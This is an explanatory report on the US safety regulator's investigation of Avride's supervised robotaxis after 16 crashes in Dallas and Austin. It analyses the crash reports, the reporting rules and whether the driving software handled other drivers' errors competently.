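# The NHTSA investigation of Avride's robotaxis after 16 crashes in Texas

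## What are Avride's robotaxis, and who regulates them?

Avride is a self-driving car company based in Austin, Texas, whose cars carry paying passengers in Dallas through the Uber app. On 6 May 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened a defect investigation into the system that drives them. Its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) cited 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, which caused property damage and one alleged minor injury (*ODI Resume*, 2026). A human operator was in the driver's seat during each crash. In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles because it could make a car change lanes, merge or veer without yielding to other vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

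### From Yandex to the Uber app

Avride grew out of work that engineers at Yandex, the Russian internet company, began in 2017. In 2024, Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian business, and Yandex founder Arkady Volozh turned what remained into Nebius, an Amsterdam company that mainly sells computing power for AI. Nebius started with 1,300 employees, $2.5 billion in cash and the self-driving technology, according to The Next Web's *Uber’s robotaxi partner crashed 16 times in four months*.

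Nebius still owns Avride. Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes Avride Group, Inc. as a subsidiary, and the company's results of 12 August 2026 again include Avride in the group (Nebius, 2026). Avride's recall report is dated a week after those results.

Avride sells its services through Uber, which is also one of its backers. The two companies announced their partnership in October 2024. On 22 October 2025, Avride announced up to $375 million in "strategic investments and commercial commitments" from Uber and Nebius together, but did not break the figure down. The money was meant to expand the fleet, eventually to 500 vehicles, according to The Next Web. Avride also builds sidewalk delivery robots, which share technology with the cars and carry Uber Eats orders in Jersey City, Austin and Dallas, but NHTSA's case concerns only the cars.

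Those cars are battery-electric Hyundai Ioniq 5s that Avride fits with its own driving system. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 200 in May 2026. The August recall covered 223 vehicles, and in November the company still put its fleet at "200+", so the fleet has stayed well short of 500.

The Dallas service opened on 3 December 2025. Uber (2025) said that day that it covered nine square miles, including Downtown, Uptown, Turtle Creek and Deep Ellum. Anyone in the area who requests an UberX, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric may get an Avride car at no extra cost. The app notifies the rider, who can switch to an ordinary car. Riders can improve their chances of getting a robotaxi in the app's settings.

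Dallas was the fourth US city where Uber offered robotaxis, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Teams With Avride to Offer Robotaxi Rides in Dallas* (2025). In the other three (Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta), the cars belonged to Alphabet's Waymo and had nobody at the wheel. Avride's cars had what Uber called an "on-board specialist" in the driver's seat, and Uber said they would operate without one "in the future".

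*100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you’ve never heard of* (Koetsier, 2026) is the latest account of the service, an interview with Avride's chief commercial officer, Sergei Kirillov, published on 4 November 2026. By then Avride had completed more than 100,000 rides on Uber in Dallas and driven more than 2 million autonomous miles. (Kirillov spoke of roughly nine months of operation, so the interview may have taken place a month or two before publication.) Every car still carries a safety operator, and Avride plans to start running without them in 2027. Kirillov described the present deployment as "mostly for learning" and not mostly for profit, although members of the public are paying for the rides. Avride also has a commercial reason to remove the operators, since the economics of a robotaxi do not work, as Koetsier puts it, until the safety driver is gone.

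Avride has its headquarters in Austin and uses the city for testing. Avride's *Safety Driver*, a job advertisement published after the Dallas launch, was for people to supervise cars on roads throughout Austin. The Next Web wrote that the 16 crashes happened on rides booked through Uber's app, but that cannot be right for the Austin crashes if Avride's passenger service runs only in Dallas. ODI said only that "many" of the crashes occurred in Dallas, and did not specify how many of the cars had a passenger on board.

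### The driving system and the person in the seat

In regulatory terms, Avride's product is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all of the driving while the system is engaged. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while an ADS drives it, whether or not a human operator rides along.

Such systems are usually classified on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the engineering body SAE. Level 2 is driver assistance. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead and lane keeping holds the car between the lines, but the human remains the driver and has to watch the road throughout. Levels 3 to 5 are ADS, and Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) makes the same division. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about its crash-reporting rules, explains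 that an ADS performs the entire "dynamic driving task" without driver involvement, within a defined "operational design domain". The dynamic driving task includes steering, braking and accelerating, as well as watching the traffic and responding to it. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the developer built the system, such as a particular area, type of road or kind of weather.

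Avride's cars have a person at the wheel watching the road, as do cars using Level 2 driver assistance. A Level 2 system is designed to always need a driver to catch what it misses. Avride's automated driving system (ADS) is meant to drive without that help, but the company keeps a person in the seat because it is not yet ready to run the cars without one.

That person is the safety operator, a trained worker who watches the ADS and can take over the controls. NHTSA calls this worker an "in-vehicle operator" and Avride a "Vehicle Operator". Industry guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium uses "in-vehicle fallback test driver". AVSC (2019) covers how companies should select these drivers, train them in ordinary driving and then in handling an ADS, introduce them to public roads and re-evaluate them periodically.

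According to Avride's job advertisement, the operators in Austin alternate between driving by hand and supervising the car in autonomous mode. They work eight- or ten-hour shifts at $25 an hour for a third-party firm that employs them on Avride's behalf. They must stay "alert and distraction free", check the car before it goes out, upload software and write reports on how the system behaved. Avride asks for at least three years with a US license, no drink- or drug-driving offenses in the past five years, and experience in a job that demands strong driving skills, such as motorsport racing.

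### A regulator that acts afterwards

No federal agency approved Avride's ADS before it carried passengers, because US law does not require such approval. Vehicle makers certify their own products as meeting federal safety standards, and none of those standards specifies how well an ADS must drive. Texas did not fill this gap either, since its rules on self-driving cars are among the most permissive in the country. The Next Web noted that crash reports prompted the investigation and that the cars had no pre-deployment standard to meet.

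NHTSA's authority begins once a product is on the road. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act classes an automated driving system (ADS) as "motor vehicle equipment", the same legal category as tires and child seats, so ordinary defect law applies to it. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and remedy it through a recall, which for an ADS usually means a software update. If NHTSA suspects an unreported defect, it can demand data, investigate and ultimately order a recall. Equipment has a safety defect if its design, construction or performance creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. Engineers can test a brake hose against a specification, but for software that decides when to change lanes, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) has to judge the quality of the driving. The subject line of the Avride case is accordingly "conflict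 avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness".

The case is numbered PE26003. PE stands for preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an NHTSA defect investigation, in which ODI gathers evidence on the scope and severity of a suspected problem. Opening one means that ODI has grounds to suspect a defect but has not concluded that the product is defective.

ODI watched video of every crash before opening this investigation. Avride recounts in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that ODI then sent it an information request on 26 June 2026. This letter requires the company to answer questions and hand over data.

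### How NHTSA hears about a crash

NHTSA learned of the 16 crashes from Avride, which was required to report them. Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 has required named companies to report crashes that involve driving automation. The order first covered 108 carmakers, technology firms and ride-hailing companies, and it now covers 106. Avride's crashes fell under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which has been in effect since 16 June 2025.

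A company must report a crash if it happened on a public road in the United States and the automated driving system was engaged at impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before, so a crash still counts if the safety operator takes the wheel just before the collision. The report is due within five calendar days of the company learning of the crash if anyone died or went to a hospital for treatment, an air bag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user" was hit.

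Companies must report less serious crashes monthly, by the fifteenth of the following month. A crash with property damage qualifies if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. It also qualifies, however small the damage, if the company's vehicle was the only one involved or struck something rather than being struck. NHTSA chose these conditions to filter out the many cases in which another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi. Avride must therefore report a scrape that its car causes by changing lanes, whatever the repair costs, but may not have to report a light tap from behind at a red light. If a minor crash happens on 1 February and the company hears of it that day, it has until 15 March to report it.

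Reporting rules are much looser for Level 2 cars. Their makers must report crashes that involve a death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment or a vulnerable road user being struck, but not crashes that result only in a tow-away or property damage. A crash that dents a van and hurts nobody therefore appears in the federal data if an Avride car caused it, but not if a private car using Level 2 assistance did. NHTSA justifies the difference by saying that an ADS has more control over the driving.

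Companies do not have to report near misses, because the order defines a crash as a physical impact. In 2026 NHTSA declined to extend reporting to events without an impact, citing the burden on companies. For a supervised fleet like Avride's, the data therefore include crashes that neither the ADS nor the operator prevented, but leave out the times the operator braked soon enough to avoid one.

The company writes the crash report, which is a form with a short narrative. One of Avride's, republished in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the other party (an SUV), what the Avride car was doing (proceeding straight), the type of road, the weather, the time of day, whether a vehicle was towed or an air bag deployed, the kind of operator on board, and whether the car was within its operational design domain.

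NHTSA publishes the reports every month after removing personal information and details that the company claims as confidential business information. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the guide to the published data, companies can make that claim for the software version, and a redaction does not mean that the agency has ruled on the claim. The public sees only the first 11 characters of a vehicle's identification number, but a substitute code shows whether the same car appears more than once. In the narratives, Xs replace the day of the month and the street names. For example, another Avride report on Platform Aeronaut describes a collision with a pickup truck at 4:50 PM on an unnamed street in Dallas on an unspecified day in February 2026. These omissions make it hard for an outsider to match the crash to a police record or a traffic camera.

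These reports have two other limits as evidence. First, they are unverified. NHTSA wants them while the evidence is fresh, accepts allegations as sufficient, and rejected proposals for an independent check because it would cause delays. Second, they omit the number of miles the fleet drove during the period, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. The form records the odometer reading of the car that crashed but nothing about the rest of the fleet. NHTSA calls the order "an early-warning mechanism" and says it is not meant to compare companies' technology. The agency can ask for mileage once it investigates.

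ODI's opening résumé for PE26003 lists 18 entries but covers 16 crashes, each with its own report, because three of the entries are versions of one report, 31101-13612. NHTSA gives every report an ID and adds a version number each time the company files an update, so 31101-13612-3 is the third version of that report. NHTSA uses the latest version in its own charts. Avride wrote in its recall report to NHTSA that the agency had cited 21 incidents, reported between December 2025 and April 2026, but ODI's list supports 16.

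## What happened in the 16 crashes?

Most public information about the individual crashes comes from Avride's own crash reports, which are available in the official data files that accompany NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* and in Platform Aeronaut's copies. The opening résumé describes ODI's video footage only in general terms and does not match it to particular reports.

The table uses the latest version of each report and labels each crash with the last five digits of its report ID, so 13612 stands for 31101-13612. The listed speed is the Avride car's. The form has no entry for the other vehicle's speed, so a low listed speed does not always mean a gentle collision.

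| Report | Month | City | Speed | What the Avride car was doing | What it collided with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13612 | Dec 2025 | Dallas | 14 mph | Passing a parked pickup | The pickup's open door | Minor damage to both; a later injury claim, which Avride has since removed from its entry |
| 13616 | Dec 2025 | Dallas | 20 mph | Changing lanes to the left | Van | Damage to both |
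| 13621 | Dec 2025 | Dallas | 17 mph | Driving straight | Dumpster | Damage to the Avride car |
| 13624 | Dec 2025 | Dallas | 7 mph | Changing lanes to the right | Heavy truck | Damage to the Avride car |
| 13625 | Dec 2025 | Austin | 4 mph | Pulling away at a green light | Tow truck ahead | Damage to both |
| 14066 | Jan 2026 | Austin | 3 mph | Following a pickup | Pickup stopping to turn left | No damage to the Avride car |
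| 14070 | Jan 2026 | Austin | 7 mph | Starting a left turn behind a pickup | Pickup braking for a bus | Minor damage to both |
| 14148 | Feb 2026 | Dallas | 30 mph | Crossing an intersection | SUV coming from a stop sign | Minor damage to both |
| 14150 | Feb 2026 | Dallas | 2 mph | Changing lanes to the left | Pickup | Minor damage to both |
| 14166 | Feb 2026 | Dallas | 3 mph | Pulling away with a passenger | SUV crossing lanes to park | Damage to both |
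| 14200 | Mar 2026 | Dallas | 5 mph | Pulling away in a construction zone | SUV passing it | Damage to both; Avride car needed a tow |
| 14235 | Feb 2026 | Austin | 20 mph | Driving straight at a green light | SUV turning left | Damage to both |
| 14286 | Mar 2026 | Austin | 22 mph | Driving straight | SUV leaving a parking lot | Damage to both; Avride car needed a tow |
| 14328 | Mar 2026 | Dallas | 27 mph | Approaching an intersection | SUV crossing lanes to turn left | Damage to both; both needed a tow |
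| 14509 | Mar 2026 | Dallas | 19 mph | Driving straight | SUV turning right from a stop sign | Damage to both; both needed a tow |
| 14653 | Mar 2026 | Dallas | 24 mph | Driving straight | Car turning right into a garage | Damage to both |

### Places, speeds and conditions

Eleven of the crashes happened in Dallas and five in Austin. Avride has worked in Austin since October 2024, and its *First Responder Interaction Plan* describes that work as "strictly R&D", so the five crashes there happened during testing, not on Uber rides.

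The 16 crashes involved 14 cars. NHTSA's substitute codes for the vehicles show that one Ioniq 5 hit a dumpster in Dallas in December and ran into a pickup in Austin in January, so Avride evidently moves cars between the two cities. Another hit a truck in December and collided with an SUV in March, both in Dallas. A bad brake or camera on a single car could not have caused all 16 crashes. The 14 cars span three model years (2023, 2025 and 2026) and have Avride's driving system in common.

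The Avride cars were going between 2 and 30 mph, with a median of 15.5 mph, and seven were going less than 10 mph. No air bag deployed in any of the crashes, and Avride did not report that anyone went to a hospital. Four Avride cars needed a tow, all in March, and in two of those crashes (14328 and 14509) the other vehicle needed one too. Towing is a poor guide to severity, because one of the four cars had been going 5 mph and Avride did not explain why it could not drive away.

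Avride reported clear weather for 15 of the crashes and partly cloudy skies for the other. The crashes happened between 7:31 AM and 6:25 PM, and only the 6:25 PM crash, in January, came after sunset. Avride also reported that every car, including one in a construction zone, was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions the system was built to handle.

Other entries on the form are less informative. Avride gave its automation version as "v1.0" in all 16 reports, so an outsider cannot tell whether a car that crashed in March was running newer software than one that crashed in December. It also classed every location as a "street", which NHTSA's 2025 guide defines as a road away from an intersection. But in its own narratives, Avride places at least four crashes at intersections. (The guide's definitions date from the previous version of the reporting order, so the categories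 may have changed.) Where a box and a narrative disagree, the narrative is probably better evidence.

### Changing lanes into another vehicle

In three crashes, all in Dallas, the Avride car moved sideways into a vehicle in the next lane. *Report 31101-13616* (2026) describes the fastest of these. Late one morning in December, the Avride car was in the right lane when it came up to a pickup parked in its way and began to move left at 20 mph. Its left side hit the right side of a van driving in the left lane, so the van was alongside when they touched. Avride did not suggest that the van had sped up or left its lane.

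The truck in *Report 31101-13624* (2026) was also driving along its lane. The Avride car was moving from the left lane to the right at 7 mph when its front right corner hit the truck's rear left, which means that most of the truck was already ahead of the car. Avride gave no reason for the lane change. The collision damaged the car but caused no reported damage to the truck, which Avride described as both a heavy truck and a dairy truck.

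In the February collision, the car was doing 2 mph in slow traffic when it began to move from the right lane to the left. At about the same time, a pickup in the left lane drove up beside it. Avride wrote in *Report 31101-14150* (2026) that the pickup was "mostly past" when the car's left front hit its right rear. This is the only one of the three lane-change crashes in which Avride said the other driver played a part. The gap may well have been open when the car began to turn and closed a moment later. But a car at 2 mph can stop almost at once, and this one kept turning until it hit the pickup.

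### Hitting something at the side of the lane

The shortest of Avride's 16 crash accounts, in *Report 31101-13621* (2026), describes a car hitting a stationary dumpster on the right side of a Dallas road at 17 mph. Avride did not mention traffic in the next lane, a narrow street or anything else that would have kept the car from giving the dumpster more room. No other road user's driving could explain the collision.

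The other object was a truck door. In *Report 31101-13612* (2026), a car passing at 14 mph hit the open front left door of a pickup parked at the right-hand curb, then pulled over. Avride wrote that both of the pickup's doors were open as the car approached, so on this account nobody swung a door into its path at the last moment.

In both crashes, the right side of the Avride car made contact, which suggests that the car passed too close to the obstacle rather than hitting it head-on. Determining whether the system failed to detect the dumpster and the door, or detected them and left too little space, would require Avride's logs.

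### Running into the vehicle ahead

Three Avride cars ran into the back of another vehicle. All three were in Austin, at 7 mph or less.

In December, an Avride car was waiting at a red light in the center lane when a tow truck moved from the right lane into the space in front of it. When the light turned green, both vehicles went slowly into the intersection, and the tow truck stopped abruptly. Avride wrote in *Report 31101-13625* (2026) that the safety operator braked, but the car still hit the back of the truck at 4 mph. This is the only one of the 16 narratives in which an operator tries to prevent the crash, as the news article *Uber partner Avride is under investigation for self-driving crashes* (2026) also noted.

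In one of the January crashes, a pickup and the Avride car behind it were starting a left turn after stopping at a traffic light. A bus then turned left from the lane to their right, against traffic rules, and cut off the pickup. The pickup braked hard, and the Avride car hit it at 7 mph, according to *Report 31101-14070* (2026).

In the other January crash, described in *Report 31101-14066* (2026), a pickup that was about to turn left at an intersection stopped, and the Avride car behind it did not stop in time. The Avride car was going 3 mph and was not damaged. Avride did not mention any damage to the pickup.

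Avride attributed each of these collisions to the vehicle ahead stopping. Two of the stops were sudden, and both happened just after the cars had pulled away from a light, when traffic is still bunched up. However, the car behind controls the gap, and at these speeds a few more feet would probably have prevented the collisions. Stopping before a left turn is also routine in city driving.

### Other drivers moving into the car's path

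In the remaining eight crashes, according to Avride, another driver moved into the path of the Avride car. These crashes happened at higher speeds, with a median of 21 mph, and included all four that ended with a tow.

Three of the drivers came in from the side:

- The highest speed on the list is in *Report 31101-14148* (2026). An Avride car was crossing a Dallas intersection at 30 mph when an SUV drove in without stopping properly at its stop sign. The front of the SUV hit the car's left rear, so the car was almost through.
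- In *Report 31101-14509* (2026), the driver of an SUV ignored a stop sign and turned right onto the road where an Avride car was going 19 mph. Both vehicles needed a tow.
- The SUV in *Report 31101-14286* (2026) came out of a parking lot in Austin, again without stopping properly. Its left front hit the right front of an Avride car going 22 mph, which needed a tow.

Three other drivers turned across the Avride car's path from another lane. In Austin, an SUV was waiting at a red light in the middle lane. When the light changed, an Avride car drew level with it in the left lane at 20 mph, and the SUV turned left without signaling, Avride wrote in *Report 31101-14235* (2026). In Dallas, an SUV cut across two lanes from the right to turn left and hit the right side of an Avride car that was approaching the intersection at 27 mph, according to *Report 31101-14328* (2026). The light was just changing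 from red to green. Both vehicles needed a tow.

The third turn was to the right. An Avride car had just driven through a green light in the right lane at 24 mph when a car on its left made what Avride called a "last second" turn into a parking garage. The right side of that car collided with the left front of the Avride car, according to *Report 31101-14653* (2026).

The last two crashes in this group began with an Avride car stopped in the right-hand lane at a pick-up. In *Report 31101-14166* (2026), the passenger had just got in and the car was moving off at 3 mph when an SUV in the next lane, crossing two lanes at once to park, touched the car's left front with its right rear. This is the only narrative in which Avride mentioned a passenger on board, though cars in other crashes may have carried passengers too. The seat-belt entry listed in NHTSA's guide could show this, since one possible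 answer is "No Passengers in Vehicle", but Platform Aeronaut's copies of the reports leave that entry out.

In *Report 31101-14200* (2026), an Avride car arrived for a pick-up in a construction zone where cones separated opposing lanes of traffic, but there were too many riders for the car. As it pulled away without them at 5 mph, an SUV moved into the oncoming lane to pass it, met oncoming traffic and cut back in. The SUV's right rear again hit the car's left front. By Avride's account, the car did not hit a cone or any other obstruction, so the crash belongs with these rather than with the dumpster crash.

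In both pick-up crashes, the SUV was mostly past the Avride car when they touched. The Avride car was just starting to move and could in principle have waited a few seconds longer. The stop-sign crash at 30 mph looks much harder to prevent, since the SUV hit the Avride car from the side when the car had nearly cleared the intersection. In its narratives, Avride attributes all eight crashes to another driver, but its cars had a better chance of avoiding some than others.

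### An even split, with a shift over time

By Avride's account, its car ran into something in eight of the crashes, and somebody drove into its path in the other eight. The real ratio of such collisions is probably different, because the reporting rules tend to leave out small bumps by other drivers but not those by Avride's cars. In the 30 mph crash, the SUV struck the Avride car, so Avride presumably expected the "minor damage" to exceed the $1,000 reporting threshold.

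In all seven crashes from December and January, an Avride car ran into something. Only one of the nine crashes from February and March happened that way, when an Avride car was changing lanes at 2 mph. *Uber partner Avride is under investigation for self-driving crashes* quotes a May statement in which Avride said it had made "targeted technical and operational mitigations" after each reported incident from December to March. The drop in collisions caused by Avride's own cars is consistent with those fixes working.

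Still, this is weak evidence that the fixes worked. The numbers are small, Avride wrote all the narratives, and ODI's list of the company's crashes in those months is incomplete. For example, it omits a January crash in Dallas. According to *Report 31101-13952* (2026), a driver ran a stop sign and hit an Avride car, and the rider and the safety operator both alleged minor injuries. Including any such crashes would make the early months look less one-sided.

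### The one alleged injury

The only injury that ODI counted among the 16 crashes came from the one involving a pickup door in Dallas. Avride reported no alleged injuries in the other 15. The history of the Dallas crash explains why ODI's list includes three versions of report 31101-13612, and why NHTSA's documents are now inconsistent about it.

The crash happened at 5:11 PM one day in December 2025. Both vehicles had minor damage. Avride said nobody at the scene reported an injury, showed signs of one or asked for medical attention. It named the Dallas Police Department as the investigating agency.

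On 16 January 2026, the other party's insurance company notified Avride of an injury. Avride had no proof that anyone was hurt, but an allegation is enough under NHTSA's reporting order. Avride therefore changed the highest alleged severity in the report to a minor injury without hospitalization.

When ODI opened its investigation on 6 May, the NHTSA résumé counted one injury incident and referred to "one alleged minor injury". Shepardson (2026), in *NHTSA Opens Probe into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas*, used a similar qualification, "one reported minor injury". *Uber partner Avride is under investigation for self-driving crashes* dropped the qualification and stated as fact that one of the truck's occupants had "sustained a minor injury".

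Later in May, Avride revised the report again and changed the entry back to property damage with no injury reported. It explained that it had followed up on the insurance claim and received no information or documents to support the alleged injury. It added that the other party and their representatives had stopped communicating as of 8 May, 16 weeks after the insurer's notice and two days after ODI opened the case. This is version 5 of the report, but the résumé lists only the first three versions.

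There are good reasons to doubt that anyone was hurt. The car clipped a door at 14 mph, nobody complained at the scene, and the claim arrived weeks later with no supporting evidence. But Avride did not say that the claimant had withdrawn the allegation. NHTSA's guide defines the entry on the form as the highest severity "confirmed or alleged", and an insurer did allege an injury, so ODI's wording is still accurate and Avride's earlier entry was arguably correct. NHTSA's charts should now count the crash as property damage only, even though the résumé for PE26003 still lists one injury.

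## Why does NHTSA question the software when Avride often blames the other driver?

NHTSA is asking how well Avride's software drives, not who broke the traffic rules. A car can miss an easy chance to brake before a crash even when the other driver failed to yield. That is the most likely reason ODI counted eight crashes that Avride attributes to other drivers.

### What ODI alleges

In the document opening the investigation, NHTSA tied each of the 16 crashes to at least one of three driving behaviors: changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and responding to stationary objects that partly block the lane. In the videos, the agency saw Avride's cars change lanes into nearby vehicles or into their path, fail to slow or stop for traffic ahead, fail to slow for or avoid vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects.

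ODI's description closely matches Avride's own accounts of the lane changes, the rear-end collisions and the objects at the side of the lane. They differ on the eight crashes in which another driver moved into the Avride car's path. Avride wrote that the other driver cut in, and ODI wrote that the Avride car did not respond as it should have, but both can be true of the same crash.

ODI concluded that the system's performance "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" in these behaviors, but it did not define either term. In ordinary usage, an assertive driver takes a gap and expects others to make room, while a competent driver correctly judges whether there is a gap. An incident in Austin in November 2025, before the period ODI cited, illustrates assertiveness. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13439*, another driver was signaling to move into the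 Avride car's lane, and the Avride car drove past, making the driver wait. That driver later cut in front of the Avride car and drove off. Many human drivers would have done what the Avride car did, and it may have been legal.

The Next Web attributed to NHTSA the phrase "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability", which differs from the agency's own wording. It inferred from the phrase that Avride had programmed its cars to act decisively without giving them the perception to do so safely. ODI has not said that; it used the word "may" and has not yet identified a cause.

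ODI added that the driving "may also constitute traffic safety violations", without naming any laws or crashes. The most likely violations are in the lane-change and rear-end crashes, since drivers generally have to check that a lane is clear before entering it and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In those crashes, ODI may dispute Avride's position on who was at fault as well as the competence of its software.

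ODI also reserved the right to consider other driving behaviors if new evidence casts doubt on the system's competence in them. It said it would assess the "safeguards already in place" and anything Avride did after a crash to prevent another, so the investigation covers both the safety operators and Avride's software fixes.

### How Avride's reply holds up

In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), Avride said it would cooperate. It said that a trained safety operator was on board during each crash, that speeds were typically low, and that other road users had "precipitated" many of the crashes. It also said it had made technical and operational changes in response to each reported incident.

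ODI agrees that operators were present during the crashes. Their presence doesn't show that the software drove well, and the crashes happened despite their supervision.

Avride is also right that the speeds were low, which helps explain why nobody was seriously hurt. But low speed is a poor defense of the driving, because a slow car needs very little room to stop.

The word "many" is fair if Avride's narratives are accurate. In eight of them, Avride blames a driver who moved into the car's path, and in two more it blames a tow truck that stopped abruptly and a bus that cut off the pickup ahead. But in at least four crashes, nobody else can be blamed for moving into the Avride car's way. Those crashes involved the dumpster, the open pickup door, and the van and heavy truck that were driving along their own lanes. "Precipitated" is also a weaker claim than "caused", because another driver can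 start a sequence of events that the Avride car still has time to end safely.

The fixes are harder to check because Avride entered the same software version, "v1.0", in all 16 reports. Its later recall report to NHTSA lists three relevant software updates made between 5 January and 26 March 2026. Avride has since begun entering release names on the crash form. According to a monthly report filed in June 2026 and reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, an Avride car running release RC-03-27 collided with a passenger car while changing lanes. Lane-change crashes therefore did not stop after March, although the form's "changing lanes" entry does not show which vehicle moved into the other.

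### Legal fault and competent driving

Fault under traffic law depends on who had to yield, stop or signal, while defect law concerns whether a product creates an unreasonable risk. A robotaxi can therefore have a defect even when the other driver is at fault. In a city, it will meet drivers who run stop signs and turn from the wrong lane, and its passengers are at greater risk if it handles them worse than a careful human would.

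Developers of self-driving vehicles accept in principle that their software should cope with other drivers' errors. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, gives an example in its post *Sharing the road with aggressive drivers*. A speeding driver swerved in front of one of its trucks with less than 3.5 feet of clearance, and the truck slowed just in time. Aurora chose the example to promote its system, so it doesn't show how often the trucks succeed, but the company evidently expects them to handle such errors.

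No one can expect the driver with the right of way to avoid every crash. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a page from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, warns that such a driver may not notice in time to brake that someone is failing to yield. Caution can also lead to crashes. In *Report 31101-14236* (2026), which ODI did not cite, an Avride car in Dallas stayed stopped at a green light because an SUV was blocking its way, and the pickup behind drove into it. A system that braked for every vehicle that might cut in would probably get hit from behind more often.

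So timing matters a great deal. As a rough illustration, suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 0.7 g, a hard stop on dry pavement. At speed *v*, it travels 0.5*v* before it starts braking and *v*²/(2 × 0.7*g*) afterwards, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The total is about 65 feet at 30 mph, 39 feet at 22 mph and 5 feet at 5 mph.

In *Report 31101-14286*, for example, the Avride car was going 22 mph when an SUV came out of a parking lot. Under these assumptions, the car could have stopped if it had recognized the danger about 1.2 seconds before reaching the point of collision. It would have needed less warning if slowing down was enough to let the SUV get out of the way. If the SUV appeared half a second before impact, no driver could have stopped.

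Avride did not give distances or times in any of the eight accounts, or say that its car braked, slowed or steered away. The accounts are only a few sentences long, so the omission does not prove that the car failed to react, but it leaves that central question open. The table lists the main thing to look for in each video.

| Report | What the other driver did, according to Avride | What to look for in the video |
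|---|---|---|
| 14148 | Did not stop properly at a stop sign | Whether the SUV was plainly not slowing before the Avride car entered the intersection |
| 14509 | Ignored a stop sign and turned right | How early the SUV's speed gave away that it would not stop |
| 14286 | Left a parking lot without stopping properly | Whether anything hid the SUV until the last moment |
| 14235 | Turned left from the middle lane without signaling | Whether the SUV began turning before the Avride car drew level |
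| 14328 | Crossed two lanes to turn left | How long the SUV took to cross, and when the light turned green |
| 14653 | Turned right across the Avride car's lane | How far ahead the other car was when it began turning |
| 14166 | Crossed two lanes to park | Whether the SUV was already moving over when the Avride car pulled away |
| 14200 | Cut back in to escape oncoming traffic | Whether the oncoming traffic was visible when the Avride car pulled away |

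ODI has this footage, but The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm Is Being Investigated for Crashes With Safety Drivers* notes that NHTSA has not released it. Avride's logs would show when the software detected the other vehicle, where it predicted that vehicle would go, and when it commanded braking, none of which a camera can record. With the footage and logs, an engineer could work out whether a prompt response would have prevented the crash.

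Avride named an investigating agency, the Dallas Police Department, in only two of the eight reports, *Report 31101-14509* and *Report 31101-14328*. The other six crashes may have no independent finding even on legal fault.

Without seeing the video, the two pick-up crashes look like ODI's best examples of poor driving by a car that may have had the right of way. On the same assumptions as before, a car going 3 mph, as in *Report 31101-14166*, can stop in less than 3 feet. The weakest example is *Report 31101-14148*, the stop-sign crash at 30 mph. Either the video shows something Avride left out, such as an SUV visibly speeding toward the stop sign, or ODI was including even weak examples at this early stage.

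### The crashes ODI left out

Besides the 16 crashes ODI cited, Avride reported at least 18 others from December 2025 to March 2026, for a total of at least 34 in four months. The Next Web's headline, "Crashed 16 times in four months", therefore undercounts Avride's reported crashes.

ODI omitted eight of the 18 crashes. In six of those, the Avride car was standing still, which probably explains their omission. Four of the six were rear-end collisions, including one in *Report 31101-14202* (2026) after which the pickup's driver left and soon rear-ended another vehicle. *Report 31101-13626* (2026) describes a car ahead reversing into the Avride car even though the safety operator sounded the horn. *Report 31101-14418* (2026) describes an SUV swerving into an Avride car that was waiting to turn right.

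The other two also reveal little about the three behaviors. In *Report 31101-14142* (2026), the operator had switched off autonomous mode and was reversing away from a crosswalk when the car hit a vehicle behind it. In *Report 31101-13619* (2026), an Avride car in Austin was correctly slowing for a stopping school bus when an SUV came from behind and tried to squeeze between it and the car alongside.

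The remaining ten are more puzzling, because the software was driving and something was in the car's path or moved into it. Some closely resemble crashes that ODI did cite:

- In *Report 31101-13761* (2026), a pickup left a parking lot in Dallas without yielding and hit an Avride car going 30 mph. ODI left this January crash out but included the similar one in Austin in March (14286).
- In *Report 31101-13952*, a driver ran a stop sign in January and hit the right-side doors of an Avride car going 25 mph. The Avride car's air bags deployed, the rider went to a hospital, and the other driver fled. ODI instead cited the February stop-sign crash (14148), which caused minor damage and no reported injuries.
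- In *Report 31101-13620* (2026), a pickup changed lanes into an Avride car in December, much as another car did in the parking-garage crash that ODI cited (14653). Avride observed no damage in the December crash.

Four more crashes involved drivers who disobeyed signals or lane markings. In *Report 31101-14065* (2026) and *Report 31101-14518* (2026), the other driver ran a red light. In *Report 31101-14069* (2026) and *Report 31101-14147* (2026), the other driver went straight from a left-turn lane and hit an Avride car that was about to turn beside them. In those two crashes, which happened in successive months, the Avride car was heading in the same direction, and the junction may have been the same. In *Report 31101-13615* (2026), a car ahead moved over as the Avride car was entering a turn lane.

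The last two involved road signs. In *Report 31101-14068* (2026), a yield sign on the centerline tilted into the path of an Avride car, so ODI may not have considered it stationary. In *Report 31101-14650* (2026), however, the sign was already lying in the middle of the lane when an Avride car drove into it at 23 mph and sustained minor damage. This looks like the sort of failure ODI described. Perhaps ODI thought a human might well have driven over the sign too, but it has not said so.

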